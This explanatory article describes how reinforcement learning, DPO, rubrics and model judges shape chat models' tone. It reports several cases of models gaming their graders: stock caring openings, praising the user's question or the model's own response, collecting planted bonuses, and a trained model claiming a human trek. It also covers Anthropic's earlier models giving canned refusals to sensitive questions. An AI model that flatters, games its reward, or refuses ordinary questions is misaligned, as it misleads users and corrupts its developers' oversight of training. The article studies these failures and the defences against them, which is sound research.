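# How reinforcement learning shapes the tone of chat models

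## How a reward changes the way a chat model talks

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude begins with pretraining, in which a developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of writing. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the network into an assistant that answers questions. Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes responses, a scoring procedure grades each one, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Besides grades for whether a response is right, there are some that depend, by design or by accident, on how it sounds.

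Developers put effort into how a chat model sounds. In *Crafting Model Character and Products*, a chapter of a textbook on this kind of training, Lambert calls the part of post-training that shapes a model's personality, values and manner of responding "character training". He says it was largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026, so outsiders mostly learn about it by noticing that a product has changed. After OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT in February 2025, *Character training*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter, described the model's manner as changing from robotic to chipper, with more emojis and follow-up questions. OpenAI had documented almost none of the change.

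### The same facts in three tones

Tone is the manner of a response, as distinct from the information it gives. Suppose a user writes that their bread dough has not risen after the hour the recipe allowed, and asks what to do. Three possible responses follow.

| Tone | Response |
|---|---|
| Warm | "Oh no, and after all that kneading! Your kitchen was probably too cold for the yeast. Give the dough another two hours somewhere warmer, and do come back if it still looks flat." |
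| Neutral | "Your kitchen was probably too cold for the yeast. Give the dough another two hours somewhere warmer." |
| Cynical | "An hour, said the recipe, as recipes do. Your kitchen was probably too cold for the yeast. Give the dough another two hours somewhere warmer, and believe the next recipe a bit less." |

All three responses give the same cause and the same remedy. The warm response leads the user to infer friendliness and care. The cynical one assumes that recipe writers mislead people, which is different from being cold. The neutral response is, if anything, the cold one, and it assumes nothing about anyone. Tone and information can be hard to separate in practice. The word "probably" softens the sentence, but it also tells the user how certain the diagnosis is, so a model that dropped it to sound more confident would give different information.

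### Where tone enters in training

A base model, which has only been pretrained, has no settled tone. Its training text includes condolence letters, repair manuals, forum quarrels and sarcastic product reviews, and given the start of any of these, it will continue in the same tone. Pretraining therefore determines which tones a model can produce and, roughly, how likely each one is.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company begins post-training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or by existing models. The model also learns the tone of these examples. If the people who wrote them often began with "Certainly", the model will too. Lambert reports that much of character training consists of controlling such wording in the training data, including removing stock phrases.

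OpenAI then runs RL, scoring the responses with several reward signals at once. It mentions signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published statement of intended behavior, and liked by users. Each signal has a weight relative to the others, and OpenAI says the choice of signals and weights shapes the model's behavior at the end of training. Training can reward a friendly tone directly, through a signal that scores friendliness, or indirectly, through a signal for user satisfaction, if that signal scores friendly responses higher.

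### One step of reinforcement learning

In RL the model learns from responses it has just written, which researchers call rollouts, rather than imitating text that somebody else wrote, as it does in SFT. For example, the training program gives the model the question about the dough and samples four rollouts, which differ because sampling involves chance. A grader then scores a warm response 8, a neutral one 6, and a cynical one and a rambling one 5 each.

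A score of 6 means little by itself, since it might be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. A common remedy is to compare each response with the others written for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), to train a mathematics model. Older methods train a second network to estimate what score to expect; GRPO uses the group's own average. Each response receives an advantage:

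A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the score of response i, and the program takes the mean and standard deviation over the group. For scores of 8, 6, 5 and 5, the mean is 6 and the deviations are 2, 0, −1 and −1. Their squares add up to 6, and dividing by the four responses gives a variance of 1.5. The standard deviation is therefore about 1.22, and the advantages are about 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives this version of the formula. Software that divides by one fewer than the number of responses would get advantages slightly closer to zero, in the same proportions.

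The update raises the probability of the warm response, lowers that of the cynical and rambling ones, and does not push the neutral one either way. In *DeepSeekMath*, every token in a response receives the advantage of the whole response. The "Oh no", the exclamation mark, the diagnosis of the cold kitchen and the invitation to come back all get 1.63, because the grader supplied one number and the program cannot divide it among them. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and a single step changes very little. But the *DeepSeekMath* run used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 responses for each, and small changes add up when they keep going in the same direction.

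Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in reward. Scores of 7.02, 7.00, 6.99 and 6.99 produce exactly the same advantages as 8, 6, 5 and 5. This affects tone when the total reward combines a large term for correctness with a tiny bonus for warmth. If all four rollouts are correct, their scores differ only in the bonus, so training reinforces warmth at full strength no matter how small a weight the developer gave it. On prompts where the model sometimes gets the answer wrong, correctness dominates as intended.

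### The KL penalty

An update rule that only chases scores may find high-scoring text that nobody would want to read. Many developers therefore add a KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). It charges the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as SFT left it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the standard objective, which in words is:

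maximize: average reward − β × KL(new model from reference model)

The KL term is the average, over the new model's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. If the new model gives a response ten times as often as the old one did, the penalty for that response is β × ln 10, or about 2.3β. A larger β therefore penalizes change more heavily. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the scores are accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

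The objective has an exact solution. For any prompt, the best achievable model gives each response the probability

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used the same formula in an early attempt to train tone with RL, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They had the language model GPT-2 continue excerpts from books and asked people to choose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. They then trained a second model to predict those choices and used its predictions as the reward. After only 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the RL-trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

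The human labelers judged only style, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In a run without the penalty, with an automatic sentiment classifier supplying the reward, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily!" The procedure trains whichever tone the reward favors, pleasant or not. In another run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward while the text stayed fluent. The labelers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, and by the time the researchers woke up, the model was writing nothing else, however innocent the opening.

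*On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations of GRPO set β to zero, which drops the KL term. The formula for the optimum then no longer applies, and the model could in principle put all its probability on the top-scoring response, though clipping and the length of the run still limit how close it gets to that.

### Why RL amplifies manners the model already has

The solution multiplies old probabilities, so the result depends heavily on where the model starts. Suppose a model answers the dough question warmly 20% of the time, neutrally 79% and cynically 1%. If warm responses get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, with β at 0.5, the multiplier for warmth is exp(2), about 7.4. After rescaling, the model answers warmly 65% of the time. If cynical responses get the same reward instead, they rise from 1% to only 7%. Halving β to 0.25 raises the warm share to 93%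 in the first case and the cynical share to 36% in the second.

In practice, RL can only reinforce responses that appear among the rollouts, a limit the formula leaves out. If 1% of responses are cynical, a group of four rollouts contains at least one cynical response about 4% of the time, and a group of 64 does nearly half the time.

According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), a prominent view is that RL for reasoning mainly makes successful behaviors already latent in the base model more frequent. Part of the evidence is that base models often catch up with their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) directly tested how the result depends on the starting model. They used RL to train several models to produce one particular film quotation, rewarding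 only the exact words. A model that already produced it 3.5% of the time reached 99.9%. One that started at about 0.5% reached 10%, one at 0.3% barely improved, and one that never produced it learned nothing. When the researchers first used SFT to raise the 0.5% model to 14%, the same RL took it to almost 99%.

That last result suggests that SFT can make an unusual tone common enough to sample, and RL can then make it habitual. But the limit is less strict than the first results suggest. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for getting close to the quotation, the 0.5% model rose to nearly 50%. On a competition mathematics problem that another model solved 4% of the time, rewarding only the final answer raised its success rate to 10%, while giving credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92%. A response can be somewhat warm, and graders of tone often use a scale, so rewards for tone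 probably resemble partial credit. RL may therefore be able to move a model gradually toward a tone it almost never showed. This is an extrapolation, because Clay and colleagues did not test tone.

The order of the training stages also seems to matter. In the mathematics experiments of *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying RL directly to a pretrained model widened the range of problems it could solve within 32 attempts, whereas applying RL after SFT sharpened abilities the model already had. Chat models normally go through SFT first, so they are closer to the second case.

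### Features nobody meant to reward

The grader scores a whole response, so training makes everything in a high-scoring response more likely, including parts that didn't affect the score. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) gave perhaps the cleanest demonstration of this in *Echo Chamber*. They pretrained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what was in the training text. That text included three collections of worked mathematics solutions. Two presented solutions as code, each with its own recognizable conventions, and one used ordinary sentences. They then trained the models with RL on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

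That reward did not depend on format. Yet a model with 150 million parameters, which began RL with a mixture of all three, was writing almost exclusively in one of the code formats before it had gone through the problems once. A model pretrained on that collection alone had used both single and double quotation marks around the notes at the top of its code, but during RL it converged on one kind.

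The winning format was usually the one in which the model solved the most problems, but there were exceptions. In one run, a format that made up 62% of responses at the start lost to one that started at 28%. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the losing format in pretraining, it won even though it was less accurate, and overall accuracy fell. A larger model trained on the three-part mixture settled on ordinary sentences instead of code. A developer could hardly have predicted these outcomes from the reward alone. Raising the KL coefficient tenfold preserved some of the variety, with about the same final first-attempt accuracy.

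The same mechanism applies to tone, although these are mathematics models and a preference for one quotation mark is not itself a tone. If the warm responses to the dough question also tend to contain exclamation marks, run long, or end with an offer of further help, then a reward for warmth makes all of these features more common. Whether the extra features fade later depends on whether the model also produces warm responses without them and whether the grader scores those just as high.

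### Direct preference optimization

Running RL on a large model takes a lot of compute, and much of the controlled evidence about tone comes from SFT or from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method related to RL that needs less compute. DPO trains on a fixed set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. It uses no separate reward model and generates no new responses during training.

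Rafailov and colleagues derived it by turning the formula for the optimum around. If the new probability equals the old one times exp(reward / β) / Z, then the reward must equal β × log(new probability / old probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Compare two responses to the same prompt and that extra term cancels. The model's own probabilities, set against those of the reference model, therefore already define a reward, and training can adjust them until the implied rewards agree with the preferences in the data. For each pair the quantity to minimize is

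loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of the preferred response − log-ratio of the rejected response])

where a log-ratio is log(new probability / old probability) and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With a warm response to the dough question marked as preferred and a cynical one as rejected, each update raises the first relative to the second. The push is stronger on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

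DPO and RL with a KL penalty aim at the same target. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of the text better than a standard RL method did. But DPO trains on stored pairs of responses, which, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* stresses, do not come from the model as it changes. If a verbal tic develops halfway through training and appears in none of the stored pairs, no pair penalizes it. In RL, the tic shows up in the rollouts, so the grader has a chance to mark it down. *DeepSeekMath* offers some evidence that this matters, from two simpler methods that fine-tune a model on its own correct answers. Fresh samples and stored ones did about equally well early on, but fresh samples did clearly better later. Training on fresh samples also gives a model in RL more opportunities to exploit a faulty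 grader. DPO results are therefore good evidence about what a preference for some tone does to a model, but weaker evidence about what a long RL run would do.

### No answer key for tone

For some tasks the grader can be a short program. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. All the *Echo Chamber* runs used RLVR. The grader can still have gaps, but a sum has a correct final answer that the program can compare with the model's.

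Nobody has a program that can measure tone directly, so a reward for tone has to come from somebody's judgment, either through a reward model trained to predict which responses people prefer or through a language model that scores responses against written criteria. Either way, the score only approximates what the developer wants, and a response can score well without having the intended tone. People also disagree about tone. When Ziegler and colleagues had several people judge the same sets of four continuations, two labelers picked the same one as happiest 38% of the time, against 25% for random choice. The researchers, who had designed the task, agreed with one another about 62% of the time. The instruction "positive and happy" is also easy compared with "warm, but not gushing".

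Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Suppose a developer wants a considerate model and has a judge score how much care each response shows. Early in training, responses that open with "I'm so glad you reached out" score slightly higher. Several thousand steps later, the model is no more considerate, but it scores very well because it opens every response that way, whether the user has lost a parent or wants to know the boiling point of ethanol.

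*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, points out that a quality the grader leaves out can stay neglected without any malicious agent. It also cites a test of tool use in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while a model from the same family with further RL did so in 13.9%. This isn't direct evidence about tone, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists wordiness, stylistic shortcuts and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of truth) as forms of reward hacking in language models.

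The KL penalty only modestly discourages a stock opening. If the starting model already used the phrase in 5% of its responses, using it every time adds a penalty of about β × ln 20, or 3β, per response. Making the responses truly more considerate would change their wording throughout, and could easily add a larger penalty.

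## Grading tone with written criteria and model judges

A developer can usually describe the tone they want in a few sentences. Many developers turn that description into a rubric, a list of criteria that often have weights. A model judge, which is a language model instructed to score responses, then uses the rubric to score every rollout. xAI, for instance, used model judges to train the style of Grok 4.1.

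A reward model trained on people's choices, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used for happy continuations, returns a score without a reason. With a rubric, a developer can see which criterion a response failed and rewrite that criterion. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) count this among the main reasons for using rubrics. They also point out that a rubric is written in ordinary language, so its wording and format can change the scores.

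### Constitutional AI

Anthropic described an early version of this method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Its researchers wanted to train a harmless model without asking people to label harmful conversations. In the SFT stage, a model criticized and rewrote its own responses to harmful prompts, and the researchers trained a second model to imitate the rewrites. In the RL stage, a language model chose between two responses to each of about 183,000 prompts, according to one principle picked at random from a list of 16. The researchers trained a preference model (a reward model that learns from comparisons) on these choices and about 135,000 human judgments of helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward.

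Some of the principles already concerned tone. One asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as much more harmless than earlier ones. But when the researchers ran RL for too long, models could become "overly harsh" with users who sent harmful prompts, or could add comforting boilerplate, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their responses to such prompts. When one user asked whether white people are superior to other races, the model firmly rejected the idea, then assured the user that it was normal to wonder, that they were worthy as they were, and that the model was there to listen.

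The researchers tried several remedies and judged them by reading samples. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive responses. They found that the preference model was more robust when they drew on all 16 principles instead of using one throughout. When the labeling model reasoned step by step before choosing, it put nearly all its probability on one response, and models trained on those labels learned to give more extreme responses. Making the labels less certain, by forcing the probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%, worked better.

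The formula for the best achievable model, from the previous section, suggests why. Preference models usually treat the gap between two rewards as the log-odds that a judge prefers the first response. A label of 99% corresponds to a gap of ln 99, or about 4.6, and a label of 60% to a gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With β at 0.5, the first gap multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 9,800 and the second by 2.25. If the labeling model slightly prefers reassuring responses but labels them as better with near certainty, RL will favor reassurance as strongly as if the preference were overwhelming.

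Anthropic's earlier models had a different fault. They often answered sensitive questions with canned refusals such as "I can't answer that". The researchers traced this to the company's instructions to crowdworkers, which were to pick the more harmless response, since a refusal is completely harmless. For the new evaluations, the company told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one when both were similarly harmless. The models trained with AI labels did well by this standard because they were almost never evasive.

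### Anthropic's character training

Anthropic first extended the method to personality with Claude 3. According to *Claude's Character* (2024), its researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person, several of which concern tone. One begins "I want to have a warm relationship with the humans I interact with" but adds that people should understand that Claude is an AI that can't develop deep or lasting feelings for them.

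Claude then produced most of the training data. It wrote user messages relevant to a trait, such as questions about values, and wrote several responses to each, using the traits as a guide. It ranked the responses by how well they fit the traits, and Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings. No human compared responses, but researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behavior and adjusted the list of traits. Anthropic says it wanted to nudge Claude toward the traits without turning them into strict rules.

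Anthropic's account contains no measurements. It says that many people found Claude 3 more engaging and suggests that character training may be part of the reason, but it does not compare the model with a version trained without that training. It also warns that an excessive desire to be engaging would be undesirable.

The list of traits has since grown into a much more general document. In January 2026, Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* reported that Anthropic had released an updated "constitution", known internally as the "soul" doc. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says that it uses the text at various stages of training and that Claude uses it to write many kinds of synthetic training data. The same description of character can therefore shape both the examples a model imitates and the scores it receives.

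### Turning a description into a score

A constitution applies the same principles to every conversation. Rubrics can be much more specific, and some developers write a separate one for each prompt. In the simplest case, as Shan and Shao explain, the judge scores each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + wₖ × scoreₖ

Suppose a developer wants a dry, skeptical tone. A user asks whether to buy a $90 water bottle that lights up when it is time to drink, and the model writes two responses.

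Response A: "It's a bottle with a light on it. In a 2021 trial, owners of such bottles drank exactly as much water as before. They did, however, spend more time charging them."

Response B: "Ninety dollars for a bottle with a light on it is absurd. Your phone can nag you for free, and so can thirst."

| Criterion (scored 1 to 5) | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understatement | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
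| Doubt aimed at the product, not the user | 0.3 | 4 | 4 |
| Brevity | 0.2 | 3 | 4 |
| Weighted total | | 4.3 | 3.5 |

Response A wins on tone, but the model made up the trial. The developer has therefore added a rule that any response containing a false statement scores 0. A drops from 4.3 to 0, and B wins with 3.5.

The developer could instead have made accuracy a fourth criterion, on which A scores 1 and B scores 5, and reduced the other weights to make room. With a weight of 0.1 for accuracy, A would still score higher overall, by 3.97 to 3.65. B scores higher only if accuracy has a weight of more than one sixth. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends weighting factual correctness more heavily than style for this kind of reason, and adding negative criteria, or "pitfalls", for frequent or serious errors.

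A veto can weaken the training signal for tone under GRPO, which compares the responses within a group. Suppose the group also contains two truthful responses, C and D, with totals of 3.0 and 3.2. Without the veto, the advantages of A, B, C and D are about 1.62, 0, −1.01 and −0.61. With it, they become −1.72, 0.76, 0.41 and 0.55. The update now discourages the invented trial, as the developer wanted, but it also makes C more likely, even though C has the worst tone of the four. The difference in advantage between B and C shrinks from 1.01 to 0.35. If the model often invents facts, training will teach it much more about accuracy than about dryness.

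The judge must also notice the invention. In this example, it only has to catch the false trial more than about 19% of the time for A to score lower than B on average. But some inventions are harder to catch, and RL will favor the ones the judge misses.

### Rubicon

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, describes the most detailed public attempt to train a style this way. The researchers collected more than 10,000 rubrics, written by human experts, language models, or the two together. They then used RL to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, on just over 5,000 samples, and named the result Rubicon-preview. Each criterion has a description, a set of scored tiers, and a weight.

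One rubric, "Plain Narrative", describes a simple, restrained style of storytelling. The judge scores three criteria from 1 to 5 and gives a reason for each score. The criteria are voice and tone (calm acceptance of fate, concrete physical detail and understated emotion), content (insight that comes out of experience instead of a lecture), and language (short, plain sentences and a natural rhythm). Under the rubric, any hint of artificiality counts as a significant failure, and authenticity of style takes priority over "literary polish or technical correctness".

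A published sample shows the danger of that order of priorities. Asked when it had felt most alive, the original Qwen model replied that it doesn't have personal moments as humans do, and offered to help the user think about their own. Rubicon-preview described the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. Nothing in the response marks it as fiction, though the user may have wanted a story. The prose isn't especially plain either. It describes the narrator's body as "a symphony of ache" and turns the mountain into a companion. Anthropic's list of traits, by contrast, includes the statement that Claude is an AI and has no body.

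Huang and colleagues start from a weighted sum and add four rules. A veto cancels the rewards from every other criterion when a response fails a critical one. Saturation reduces the benefit of continued improvement on a single criterion. In the water bottle example, if understatement earned nothing beyond a score of 4, a truthful version of response A would get 3.8 instead of 4.3, and training would push the model less toward even drier responses. An interaction rule makes the value of one criterion depend on another. For example, a developer could give credit for dryness only when a response is also useful. The last rule stretches differences among high scores, where a judge might otherwise give many good responses nearly the same number.

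The order of training mattered too. When the researchers trained on strict instructions and open-ended creative tasks together, overall performance often fell. Training on each type alone revealed a trade-off they call the "seesaw effect". A model trained only for creativity and empathy lost 5.9 points on IFEval and 6.0 on Collie, two tests of following instructions exactly. A model trained only to follow instructions lost 2.2 points on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence. The researchers therefore split training into two stages. The first used instructions and fixed rubrics, many of which a program could check. The second used creative and social tasks with rubrics written for individual prompts. They present this as a practical workaround, not a definitive solution.

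| Test | What it measures | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven tests | Writing, empathy, judging and instructions | 65.29 | 70.50 |
| EQ-Bench3 | Emotional intelligence | 73.35 | 79.55 |
| Creative Writing v3 | Creative writing | 77.82 | 81.89 |
| Judgemark v2 | Ability to grade writing | 56.20 | 69.20 |
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 83.55 | 81.70 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 63.00 | 60.35 |
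| LiveCodeBench v5 | Programming | 63.77 | 59.43 |

The average after RL was also higher than the 68.08 of DeepSeek-V3, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. But the average somewhat overstates the change in style. Over a third of the gain comes from Judgemark, which measures how well a model grades writing, not how well it writes. Without that test, the average gain is 3.9 points, not 5.2. Language models also grade the creative-writing and emotional-intelligence tests, so the improvement there partly reflects learning to get higher scores from another model judge. Huang and colleagues themselves found that standard benchmarks didn't consistently match the human feedback they collected.

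The paper concludes that the training preserved general ability, but the results varied by subject. The average over five reasoning tests stayed almost level, at 73.80 before training and 73.37 after, while scores rose in competition mathematics and fell by 2.65 points in science and 4.34 in programming. The comparison covers the whole training recipe at once, so it can't show how much any one rubric or aggregation rule contributed.

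### Praise and self-praise

Early in the Rubicon project, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers looked through the rollouts with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks into types, and wrote a defense rubric that they used in all later stages. The rubric lists two tricks, which are opening a response with praise for the user's question and praising the response itself, for example by announcing that what follows is comprehensive and well structured.

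The defense rubric gives a judge model exact steps for detecting two tricks, praising the question and praising the response itself. The judge first checks whether the opening sentence both refers to the question and praises it. "This is a great question" counts, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" does not. The judge then searches the full text, including closing notes and text after bold labels, for favorable remarks about the response. A response with either trick scores 0, whatever its other merits. According to Huang and colleagues, this prevented sudden jumps in reward that had made longer training useless. A model could still pass the first check by moving its compliment to the second sentence.

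Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, ran into the same habits with its model Kimi K2. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) explains that, for tasks without checkable answers, one instance of the model wrote responses and another compared them in pairs against rubrics. Some rubrics describe qualities Moonshot wanted, such as clarity and relevance. Others exist only to prevent reward hacking, including one that forbids opening with compliments to the user or the question and another that forbids explaining why the response is good.

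Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favor responses that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous, because the rubrics discourage disclaimers and hedges and reward direct answers. A judge using them might, for instance, prefer a diagnosis of the bread dough that leaves out the word "probably".

These two projects found the tricks by accident, using judges with many overlapping biases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead built one known bias at a time into the judging and observed the model learning to exploit it. An ordinary model judge scored each response, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the response contained a chosen feature: particular words, a set format, self-praise or a blessing phrase. They used these scores to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with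 GRPO on either general instructions or health questions.

In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus, and the ordinary score stalled or fell while the total kept rising. With general instructions, this began around step 116 for the favored words and step 478 for self-praise. The model never learned to use blessing phrases with general instructions, possibly because they were too rare among the rollouts, but it learned to use them within the first hundred steps on health questions. It learned features sooner when they already tended to appear in good responses, probably because the reward for a good response also reinforced those features, as it did with the code formats in *Echo Chamber*.

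The model did worse on HealthBench when RL included a bonus for pleasant phrases. HealthBench is a set of health conversations that a judge grades with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after RL with no bonus, but only 43.2 after RL with a bonus for blessing phrases and 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. The bonus for blessing phrases caused no such loss on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares pairs of responses. The model scored 10.7 with that bonus and 10.6 after RL with none. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge is itself biased toward some of these phrases. A real judge's bias may well be weaker than a planted bonus of 0.5, so the experiment is better evidence of the order of events than of how large the damage would normally be.

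### What judges miss

Even without a planted bias, rubric training can improve style more than substance. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-4B with RL on about 320 prompts containing complex instructions. Experts had written about seven yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash acted as judge, at a total cost of about $12. On 81 prompts not used in training, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Scores improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, while some criteria for content and facts remained unmet.

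The overall gain is uncertain. Rao and Callison-Burch picked the best of ten checkpoints using the same prompts on which they reported the result. When they generated new responses and had a different judge grade them, the gain shrank to 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance.

They also tested the judge itself on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with known labels. It judged factual accuracy correctly in 87% of cases. On four qualities with graded scales, including naturalness, it chose the exact label only 38% to 58% of the time, although it was usually within one step. An error of one step matters when responses have similar scores. In the water bottle example, a one-point mistake on understatement changes the total by 0.5, more than half the gap between A and B before the veto. The judge identified 70% of the responses that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long,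 which is a problem for anyone trying to train a concise or dry tone.

Using a stronger judge reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge or a strong one. Three leading models then regraded the responses. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit and measured the share that all three models rejected. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% over the run with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

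The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. In about a third of the mistakes, a criterion required two things and the judge gave credit to a response that did only one. In others, the judge credited something the response only implied, or accepted text on the right topic that did not make the required point. Mahmoud and colleagues did not study tone, but the first kind of mistake is an obvious risk for a criterion such as "dry but never unkind".

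The rubrics themselves caused part of the problem. A panel of three models compared responses from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it had no rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

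Mahmoud and colleagues offer a likely explanation, though their evidence for it is correlational. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded a response for containing something, and less than 9% went to criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content. A model can satisfy criteria that reward content by adding text. This suggests that a tone criterion such as "shows skepticism" would encourage a model to add a sarcastic aside to every response. A dry tone depends largely on what the writer leaves out, and it is much harder to list every joke, flourish and exclamation that a response should not contain.

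### Making rubrics harder to exploit

One option is to give the judge stricter instructions. The prompts in *MetaRubric* (2026) require "substantive correctness, not tone, headings, or topical overlap", and those for its reference judges forbid credit for "generic reassurance or unsupported certainty". Instructions like these should make it harder for a soothing but empty response to pass a factual criterion, but they can't help a judge whose task is to grade tone. A developer who wants to grade both correctness and tone can ask for separate judgments, as in *Autorubric*, where the judge grades each criterion in its own call so that its grade on one is less likely to affect the others.

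Another reply is to look for flaws in the rubric before the model being trained can exploit them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one language model write a response that satisfies every criterion but does the job badly. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. With the water bottle rubric, the attacker might submit three dry-toned sentences that never say whether to buy the bottle. The revised rubric would then require a recommendation.

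Yang and colleagues tested their rubrics on pairs of responses for which the better one was known. The repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in a single attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. In later RL runs, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Most of the test pairs concerned knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code or safety. On the one set of ordinary chat, the improvement was smaller, from 64.4% to 68.5%. The method can repair a fault of tone only if the judge that confirms defects detects it.

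Developers can also try to stop training before the exploitation gets far. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the model's system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation), have the model write responses, and then compare how likely it is to write those responses with and without the rubric. As the model learns the rubric's criteria through training, the gap narrows. In the runs with the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through, at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's scores were still rising.

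*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on satisfying any particular one. To check whether a model is exploiting its judge, the researchers grade its responses every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. The gap between the two scores grows if the model is learning to exploit the training judge, and stays constant if one judge is simply more lenient. The comparison works only where the judges reward different things, because if both reward telling users that a question is excellent, their scores will rise together.

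## Grading tone by how people react

A rubric only works if the developer can describe a good tone in advance. Developers can also record how people react to responses and train the model to produce responses that get good reactions. The reaction might be a paid rater's choice between two responses, a thumbs-up in an app, a decision to keep chatting, or the mood of a simulated user. The model can learn a tone this way that nobody has put into words, but it also learns whatever else people like, including flattery.

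### Learning a score from comparisons

The standard method starts with pairs of responses to the same prompt. A rater picks the better response in each pair, and the developer trains a reward model to predict these choices. The training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and converts the scores of two responses into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

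With equal scores, each response has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives it 88%. For each pair, training minimizes the negative log of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice. This raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the score of the rejected one.

Raters don't have to explain their choices. Suppose two responses to a question about bread dough are equally accurate, but one is longer, compliments the user's patience, or agrees that the recipe was badly written. If raters choose that response slightly more often, the reward model can predict their choices better by giving extra points for length, compliments or agreement.

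RL can turn such a slight preference into a strong tendency. If raters prefer responses with some feature 56% of the time, other things being equal, the formula gives a score difference of ln(56/44), or about 0.24. With β at 0.1, the optimal model under the KL-penalized objective multiplies the odds of that feature by exp(2.4), or about 11. A model that showed the feature in half its responses before training would show it in about 92% afterward.

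### What raters prefer

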